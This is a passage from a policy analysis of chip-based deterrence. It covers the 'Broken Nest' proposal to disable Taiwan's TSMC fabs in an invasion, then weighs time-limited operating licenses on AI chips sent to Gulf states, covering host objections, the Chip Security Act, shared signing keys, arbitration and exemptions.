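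### The "Broken Nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris, two American political scientists, published "Broken Nest" in the journal of the US Army War College. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they argued that the United States and Taiwan should try to convince China's leaders that conquest would harm China more than it helped.

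The best-known part of the plan was a threat to destroy TSMC's plants, on which Chinese industry depended. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. McKinney and Harris saw that Beijing might not believe Taiwan would wreck its own most valuable industry, so they suggested a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. They also wanted plans to evacuate skilled workers, and suggested that Taiwan threaten to hit Chinese fabs with missiles. They cited Sweden as a precedent, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany invaded.

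They classed all this as deterrence by punishment, because the main harm to China would be the loss of chips it was buying. But a ruined fab would also be useless to the invader, so the threat is also deterrence by denial.

### Whether chips matter enough to Beijing

The most serious objection is that Beijing does not want Taiwan mainly for its chips. An article by the American think tank Defense Priorities says that China's leaders place a very high value on capturing the island, and quotes the analyst Mike Sweeney, who describes the dispute as a fight over "the core conception of modern China's soul."

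The condition for seizure is rV + B > C, where V is the value to China of running the captured fabs and chips, r is the fraction of that value it could obtain, B is everything else it would gain from taking Taiwan, and C is the cost of invading. Suppose B is 200 and V is 10. A lock that lowers r from 1 to 0.1 reduces China's total gain from 210 to 201, so it prevents the invasion only if C lies between those two numbers. If closing the fabs also deprived China of supplies worth 20, the range would widen to between 181 and 210. In this example, losing the supplies deters China more than losing the use of the fabs and chips, as McKinney and Harris supposed, but both losses are small compared with B.

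McKinney and Harris anticipated this objection. They could not rule out that China might invade whatever the consequences, but thought policy should not assume that its leaders are irrational. Those leaders also want economic growth and stability at home. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back then, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. McKinney and Harris also accepted that no single punishment would be enough. They combined the threat to TSMC with sanctions, armed resistance, and assurances that the United States would not support formal independence. A lock on chips or machines could be at most a small part of such a package.

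### Whether it would hurt the defenders more

Closing the fabs would also hurt countries that want to protect Taiwan. In May 2023, US congressman Seth Moulton suggested telling China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC." According to Taiwan News, Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, answered that this would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year.

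*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would harm Western AI much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage, because the West gets its best chips from Taiwan. The West would lose this supply whether the fabs were destroyed or only locked. A lock would mainly prevent a worse result, in which China ran the fabs and the West could not use them. Only fabs elsewhere, which *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building, would reduce the loss of supply.

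The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defense because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles. This is a good argument against a mechanism that triggers as soon as an invasion begins, but it is less convincing against one that stops a fab after capture, when Taiwan could no longer use the output. The article favors an embargo on chip sales to China, which would leave the plants intact.

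### What Taiwanese officials have said

In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that the White House had an emergency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied that such plans were being made, Taiwan News reported. He said there was no need to destroy the plants, because even if China owned TSMC, they could not produce chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML.

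Moulton's remark caused more anger. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defense minister, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing facilities in Taiwan. Hung Mong-kai, a lawmaker from the opposition Kuomintang, said the idea implied that "having a precious jade is a crime," according to FTV News. Chen Chien-jen, then premier, complained that accounts run by Chinese state media had edited the video to take the remarks out of context. Liu Shih-fang of the governing party called the video's spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, a campaign of "cognitive warfare."

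The Taiwanese commentator Hioe (2023) wrote that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan's military would resist it. Hioe also expected Taiwan's opposition parties, and possibly Chinese disinformation, to use the idea against the government. Repeating the threat could therefore damage the trust between Taiwan and the United States, which deterrence also needs.

These officials and commentators objected to foreigners blowing up Taiwanese property, but some Taiwanese leaders have spoken comfortably about fabs that would not work for an invader. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable." Chen used the same point to explain why demolition was unnecessary, and Wu discussed remote shutdown without objecting to it.

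### Whether a reversible lock is better than demolition

A lock that the licensor can reopen avoids part of the Taiwanese objection, because the plants survive and could work again if the invasion failed. It is also safer to automate. A false alarm that set off explosives would destroy Taiwan's most important industry, whereas one that stopped the machines would ruin some wafers and halt production for a few days. Beijing might find the lock more believable than explosives, because Taiwan would give up less by installing it.

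But the pressure to reverse the lock would be far greater than in the Gulf. If Flournoy's figure is roughly right, each day without TSMC's production would cost the world more than $5 billion. China could offer to sell chips to everyone if ASML resumed its support, and governments with failing car and electronics industries might want to accept. A lock is therefore easier to adopt than demolition but may be less likely to keep the fabs closed for years.

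The two methods differ less after a long closure. EUV machines need frequent upkeep, so after months without it they would probably need extensive repairs before they could run again. China would then have to persuade ASML to send engineers and parts as well as a signed permission.

### China's own chip production

China can now make AI chips without Taiwan, though not as well or in the same numbers. SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips on older lithography machines by printing several patterns on the same wafer. Gilli and colleagues describe this as inefficient, difficult to scale and more likely to produce defects. They see no current alternative to ASML's EUV machines for chips at 5 nanometers and below, the generations used for the best AI accelerators. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts Huawei's production at a fraction of what the American-led supply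 chain makes, but warns that Chinese firms are still acquiring the older machines.

As China makes more of its own chips, the threat of closing TSMC will deter it less, because it will lose less if the supply stops. China has been spending the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act on its chip industry every year, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*. The "Broken Nest" threat was probably stronger in 2021 than it is now, at least for AI chips, since export controls have cut China off from the best ones TSMC makes.

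Capturing working EUV lines would be very valuable to China while it cannot make advanced chips in large numbers. If China caught up, it would gain less from the fabs, and a lock on them would matter less. An expiring authorization for chipmaking machines would therefore be most useful in the next several years, but no one is likely to design, test and install one in that time.

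## Why host countries object and what terms might satisfy them

A Gulf government can block imports of chips that need a license to run, so licensing can protect chips there only if that government accepts it. The main objection is that the licensor could also disable the chips in a dispute unrelated to seizure, by refusing to renew the license.

Time-limited licenses give the licensor as much power over the host as protection against seizure. With one-month licenses, a host keeps only about 4% of the chips' value if the licensor permanently stops renewing, whether the host seized the chips or did nothing wrong. At October's rental rate, each month of refusal would cost the users of 500,000 H100s about $1 billion. The host can avoid being refused for seizure by not seizing the chips, but it cannot rule out a refusal over oil prices or a vote at the United Nations.

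Washington can already withhold parts, software updates and new chips, as a licensor might point out, but a license would give it more power over a capable host. Such a host might lose only 10% or 20% of the value of its installed chips if support ended, but would lose 96% if its license lapsed.

The licensor might also point out that abusing the power would frighten off every other buyer. This is a good argument if a manufacturer holds the power, but it is weaker for a government in a crisis. After the 18-day cutoff of Anthropic's best models in June 2026, which also affected citizens of allied countries, a Gulf minister could reasonably fear the same for chips.

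### Outages, spying, law and investment

Another reason for hosts to object is that an outage could stop chips even in a country that has no dispute with anyone. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that sovereignty should mean continuity in a crisis rather than control over where the machines are. It notes that Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited customers' use of backups abroad after the Iranian strikes. By the same reasoning, a license that someone must renew from abroad is a liability in wartime. Longer licenses and satellite links reduce the problem but do not remove it.

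The host may also suspect that license requests carry secrets out of the country. With Petrie's silicon lock, renewing the licenses for 100,000 chips once sends out about a gigabyte of random numbers, which nobody can distinguish from encrypted data by inspection. The licensor would have to let the host's engineers confirm that the data in the request comes only from a random number generator.

That risk adds little at a site where an American company already runs the cloud. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand American operators' logs, wherever the servers are. The questions that a ministry or national oil company asks an AI model can reveal its plans. The risk would matter more at a site that Humain ran itself and kept off outside networks.

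A host country can object on legal grounds that it could pay for chips, install them on its own soil and still need a foreign official's signature to use them. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls remote disabling an enormous transfer of power to the United States, and expects that Washington could order companies to disable chips in wartime. The licensor can answer that the host agreed to the terms when it bought the chips, but that consent carries less weight if the host could not have bought comparable chips elsewhere.

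Finally, lenders may charge more to finance chips that could stop working. If they asked for one extra percentage point of interest on $30 billion, the cost of Stargate UAE, the project would pay $300 million more a year. But a lender that fears the Emirates will seize the chips might charge less, because the licenses make seizure less attractive. The effect on investment depends on whether lenders worry more about the Emirates seizing the chips or the United States refusing to renew the licenses.

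### China's dispute with Nvidia

China made the most public accusation of this kind in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator said American AI experts had found that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the accusation and adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

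The regulator had its own reasons to complain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that Beijing has used American chip controls to justify large investments in Chinese chipmakers. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of what a Gulf buyer would accept, but it does show that a rival would readily cite a real lock to promote its own chips.

Nvidia's denial also makes it harder for the company to adopt operating licenses. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, Nvidia has argued that software features under the user's control are not backdoors. That argument might cover a lock that an American cloud company chose to put on its own chips, but it would not cover one whose renewal depends on the US government.

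### The F-35 and AI sovereignty

CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from the American F-35 fighter or reconsidered buying it, partly because of rising costs and partly because its software gives the United States control over it. The aircraft has no kill switch, but the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, quoted by Kellerman, explain that it depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that Washington can block.

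If buyers worry about such an indirect form of control, they will probably worry more about an explicit one. But they may accept a dependence they dislike if they see no equal alternative. Denmark chose to buy 16 more F-35s in October 2025, even while President Trump was demanding Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom.

According to CNAS, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Hardly any of those countries could build advanced AI without foreign chips, so the declaration is better evidence that they resent this dependence than that they will stop buying foreign technology. The Trump administration instead defines sovereignty as "owning and using best in class technology." A host country with chips under time-limited licenses would fall short even of that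 definition, because it would need permission to use chips it owned.

Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that even close U.S. allies have called for computing power that does not come from the United States.

### What the Gulf states have accepted so far

No Gulf official appears to have commented publicly on expiring licenses. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company had to choose between American and Chinese partners. G42 has since given up Huawei equipment and offered to let the US government monitor its chips.

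The United Arab Emirates' regional ambitions may make a time-limited license harder for it to accept. An Emirati writer says in the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips* that the country wants to produce computing power and rent it to the whole region, and calls this its most ambitious bet and the one most likely to fail. Customers throughout the region would know that a licensor able to stop the chips had power over them.

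The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still want American chips despite depending on American permission, but both have kept other options open. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* records that an Abu Dhabi fund invested in the French AI company Mistral and that an Emirati university built an AI model on a Chinese one. Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its mobile network.

### What the Chip Security Act would do

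A host might look for reassurance in American law, particularly the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks for diverted chips. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve the addition, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet published or passed the final text.

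Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version offered in June, gives Commerce a year to impose the requirement. Nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require features that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing means disabling a chip outside an approved area. An operating license also stops a chip from working when it expires, so the bill would not oblige Commerce to require one.

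The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates the text when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The amendment tells officials that the law does not direct them to require kill switches, which is different from forbidding them. It leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact and does not stop a manufacturer or owner from adding a lock voluntarily.

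Two other provisions may trouble host countries. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so only foreign buyers would bear them. Within two years, Commerce would have to study stronger measures, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, and it could later make them compulsory. What appears to be an earlier version would have had officials assess deliberate slowdowns or a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A suspicious government could see the location checks as a first step toward blocking use of the chips.

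On November 30, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American audits. The software monitors chips and is not an operating license, but the companies' reaction will be an early sign of how much oversight buyers will tolerate.

### Whether buyers would turn to Huawei

CSIS warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may turn to suppliers that look politically neutral, and says companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit. None of those companies yet makes data center accelerators on a scale close to Nvidia's, and the obvious alternative for a Gulf state is Huawei.

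Huawei could not soon replace Nvidia in the Gulf. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C does arithmetic roughly a third as fast as Nvidia's B200, so that output would equal about 200,000 B200s. The Emirates alone may import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, and Chinese companies want Huawei's chips too.

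A host also has to weigh the risk of license refusals against the weaker chips it could buy instead. Suppose the same money buys 60% as much computing power from Huawei. A host that cared only about the expected amount of computing would then switch only if it expected refusals to take away more than 40% of the locked chips' computing. That forecast would be very pessimistic for the Emirates today, but less so for a country on worse terms with Washington. The threshold will fall as Huawei's chips improve.

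Partial switching is more likely. A Gulf state might buy a few thousand Huawei chips for its most sensitive work and use locked American chips for everything else. It might also stock up on unlocked Nvidia chips before locks became mandatory. Either step would give the host some computing power that no licensor could shut off, but most of its capacity would still be under license.

If Nvidia were the only company to lock its chips, buyers could go to AMD or another American designer. Nvidia would therefore have little reason to act alone, except for customers who asked for locks.

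### Longer licenses

The simplest concession is a longer license. A one-year license would give a host up to a year to settle a dispute or find other chips. It would also let a state that seized the chips keep up to about 40% of their value, compared with 4% for a one-month license. A longer license benefits a lawful host and a seizing state equally, because the chip cannot detect which of them controls it.

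### Limits on the licensor's reasons

A contract could list the only grounds on which the licensor may refuse renewal. These might include a government takeover of the site, eviction of the operator, or removal of the chips without permission. The licensor could not then refuse renewal over an unrelated dispute, such as one about oil or Iran.

This only slightly weakens protection against open expropriation, which is easy to prove. It weakens protection more against gradual takeovers and secret orders. If the licensor had to keep renewing for three months while it gathered proof, the retained share would rise from 4% to 15%.

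The chip checks only the signature, so the licensor could still break the contract. A deposit would make the licensor's promise more believable. For example, the licensor could place $3 billion with a bank in a third country, which would pay it to the host if a tribunal found that the licensor had refused a license without justification. At October's rental rates, that would cover about three months' use of 500,000 H100s. The deposit would not weaken the lock, but someone would have to provide the money.

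### A neutral arbiter

The host and the licensor could let an outside arbiter decide whether a refusal to renew was justified. Full arbitration takes years, but an emergency arbitrator at the International Chamber of Commerce normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file. If the licensor had to renew for those 15 days, the retained share would rise from 4% to about 6%, a small increase in exchange for an independent decision.

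Fifteen days is probably enough to find out whether soldiers control a data center, but it may not be enough to judge whether a new security rule is a disguised takeover. An arbiter would also depend on the licensor to obey its ruling unless it held a signing key. A key would let the arbiter enforce the ruling itself, but would also make it another target for hackers and for pressure from the host.

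### Sharing the signatures

A host country would be best protected against a refusal to renew its licenses if it could renew them itself. But it could then seize the chips and keep using them, which the lock is meant to prevent. If the host could overrule a refusal only together with others, the lock would still give some protection against seizure.

Suppose the three signers are the United States, the Emirates and a third country, say Singapore. The result depends on how many of them must sign:

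| Signatures needed | Can the Emirates renew after a seizure? | Can the chips run if Washington refuses in an unrelated dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's alone | No | No |
| Any one of the three | Yes | Yes |
| Any two of the three | Only if Singapore or Washington also signs | Yes, if Singapore signs with the Emirates |
| All three | Only if both of the others sign | No |

If a license required all three signatures, a host country such as the United Arab Emirates could stop an American company's chips by withholding its signature. The host would still have no protection against Washington, which could do the same.

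Suppose renewing the licenses requires two of three signatures, from the Emirates, Washington and Singapore. After a seizure, the Emirates would sign for itself and need one more. If there is a 10% chance that Washington gives in and, independently, a 20% chance that Singapore does, the chance of renewal is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The Emirates keeps everything if renewal comes before the current licenses expire and 4% otherwise, so its expected share is 31%. If only Washington's signature were required, the expected share would be 14%.

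Suppose Singapore would side with the Emirates 80% of the time in an unrelated dispute. If Washington permanently refused to sign, the Emirates would then lose an expected 19% of the chips' value under the shared key, compared with 96% if Washington were the only signer. The shared key removes four-fifths of the host's expected loss from a refusal, but it also roughly doubles what the host can expect to gain from a seizure.

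The lock may still deter seizure on these terms. In the earlier example, using the chips was worth 100 to the state, and seizure brought other gains of 10 and losses of 60. With the shared key, the state's expected gains would be 41, which is less than the losses. If the losses fell to 40, the state would seize the chips, though a lock that only Washington could renew would still deter it.

The result depends on Singapore distinguishing a seizure from an unrelated political dispute. If Singapore sided with the Emirates 80% of the time in both cases, the Emirates would keep an expected 83% after a seizure, and the lock would be almost useless. If Singapore sided with the Emirates only 20% of the time in both, the Emirates would lose an expected 77% in an unrelated dispute, and the shared key would do little to reassure them.

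Both sides would therefore try to influence the third country with investments or threats. Aarne and Petrie warn of a related danger in their treaty scheme, that two of the three signers could make demands of the third. For instance, Washington and Singapore could ask the Emirates for cheaper oil in return for signing. More signers would make each one less powerful, but every renewal would need more coordination.

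Aarne and Petrie also consider having chips accept a license signed by any one of several major states, so that nobody could disable a chip unless all of them agreed. This would reassure a host country even if it held no key. The arrangement would protect owners poorly, because a captor would need to persuade only one signer. If each of three outside signers had an independent 30% chance of giving in, the captor would succeed 66% of the time, compared with 22% if two had to sign.

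Another of their ideas seems more promising. In their scheme, all signers must approve changes to the rules, but fewer can extend the rules already in force. A Gulf agreement could similarly let Washington alone authorize each new chip on arrival, and let any two signers renew its license afterward. Washington would keep full control of new deliveries but share control of the chips the host already had.

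A signer might also publicly refuse renewal while secretly signing licenses for the captor. To prevent similar deception, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signer's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs. If the chips accepted only consecutively numbered licenses, the other signers could notice a gap in the record. They might still notice too late, because nobody can revoke a license that a chip has already accepted.

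### Exemptions for hospitals and public services

A host could ask that some chips never need a license. If 5% of the chips were exempt, the retained share would rise from 4% to 9%. But on a campus of 500,000 chips, 5% is 25,000, more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. The exempt chips should therefore be unable to work together as one large cluster.

Aarne and Petrie describe a baseline that would always allow any computation in small clusters with slow network links, and might permanently allow certain approved AI models. They consider this technically very challenging for early versions of their security processor. Separate unlocked machines for hospitals and emergency services would be simpler. An exemption based on a user's stated purpose would be much riskier, because the chip cannot check whether a hospital or an army is using it.

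### Open designs

An open design would let the host's engineers check the lock for a hidden shutdown command. Open-source security projects such as OpenTitan could be a starting point. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a published design can still contain subtle weaknesses, and mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that states design the parts together and justify each choice to one another.

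Publishing the cryptography should weaken the protection very little, since a good signature scheme stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. Publishing the exact layout of the security blocks might weaken it more, because it would save an attacker months of working out how to alter the chip. The licensor could publish the logic and show the layout only to inspectors whom both sides trust.

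Openness about how the licensing mechanism works addresses host countries' fears of spying and hidden commands, but not their central objection, which is that they depend on someone else to sign the licenses, however well they understand the mechanism.

The Clipper chip is a warning here. In the 1990s the US government promoted this encryption chip, to which it would have held the keys, and CSIS says the backlash hurt American companies' sales and reputation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks differ from the Clipper chip because they need no new hardware, cannot read data and are open to scrutiny. The silicon lock would need new hardware, but an open design could give it the other two advantages.

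### What each side would have to offer

A discount could compensate a host for some of the risk. Suppose a host estimates a 2% chance each year that the licensor will wrongly and permanently stop renewing the licenses, and that the chips would have, on average, about 40% of their value left when this happened. Over four years, the expected loss is about 3% of the purchase price, or $1,300 on a $42,000 chip. For 500,000 chips, that comes to about $670 million. A cautious government would ask for more because it would fear losing the use of all its chips at once in a crisis.

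Nvidia has little reason to pay for the discount or the deposit while other customers are waiting to buy unlocked chips at full price. The US government has more reason, since it gains most from the lock. CNAS proposes that the government's AI export program help foreign buyers pay for confidential computing, and the same program could also pay for the discount or the deposit.

More chips and looser export rules would probably be worth more to a Gulf government than a discount. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) presented chip security as a way to supply partners with American technology. Huizenga's version would have the Commerce Department consider looser rules for chips with security mechanisms. A host could then accept locks in exchange for larger deliveries with less paperwork.

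The United States gave up much of its bargaining power with the Emirates when it loosened its export rules in July, though it could still offer to extend G42's approval, which ends in April 2027. It has more to offer Saudi Arabia, which still needs export licenses. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the two countries compete to build AI infrastructure instead of bargaining together. If one accepted time-limited operating licenses in return for more chips, the other might follow.

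American companies could start with the chips they own. If Microsoft put its own chips in Abu Dhabi under time-limited licenses, the Emirates would lose no power it was entitled to use, although its ministries and businesses could still lose service if a renewal were refused. The Emirates would probably accept this in exchange for a modest increase in chip supply. For chips that G42 or Humain had bought, the host government would have good reason to insist on a shared key for renewing the licenses.

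Washington could also grant several concessions together without making the lock useless. If the Emirates obtained the 15-day arbitration, an exemption for 5% of the chips and the shared key with Singapore, its expected share after a seizure would be about 36% under the same assumptions, compared with 14% with none of these terms. If Washington kept sole control of the signatures and granted only the other two terms, the share would be about 20%.
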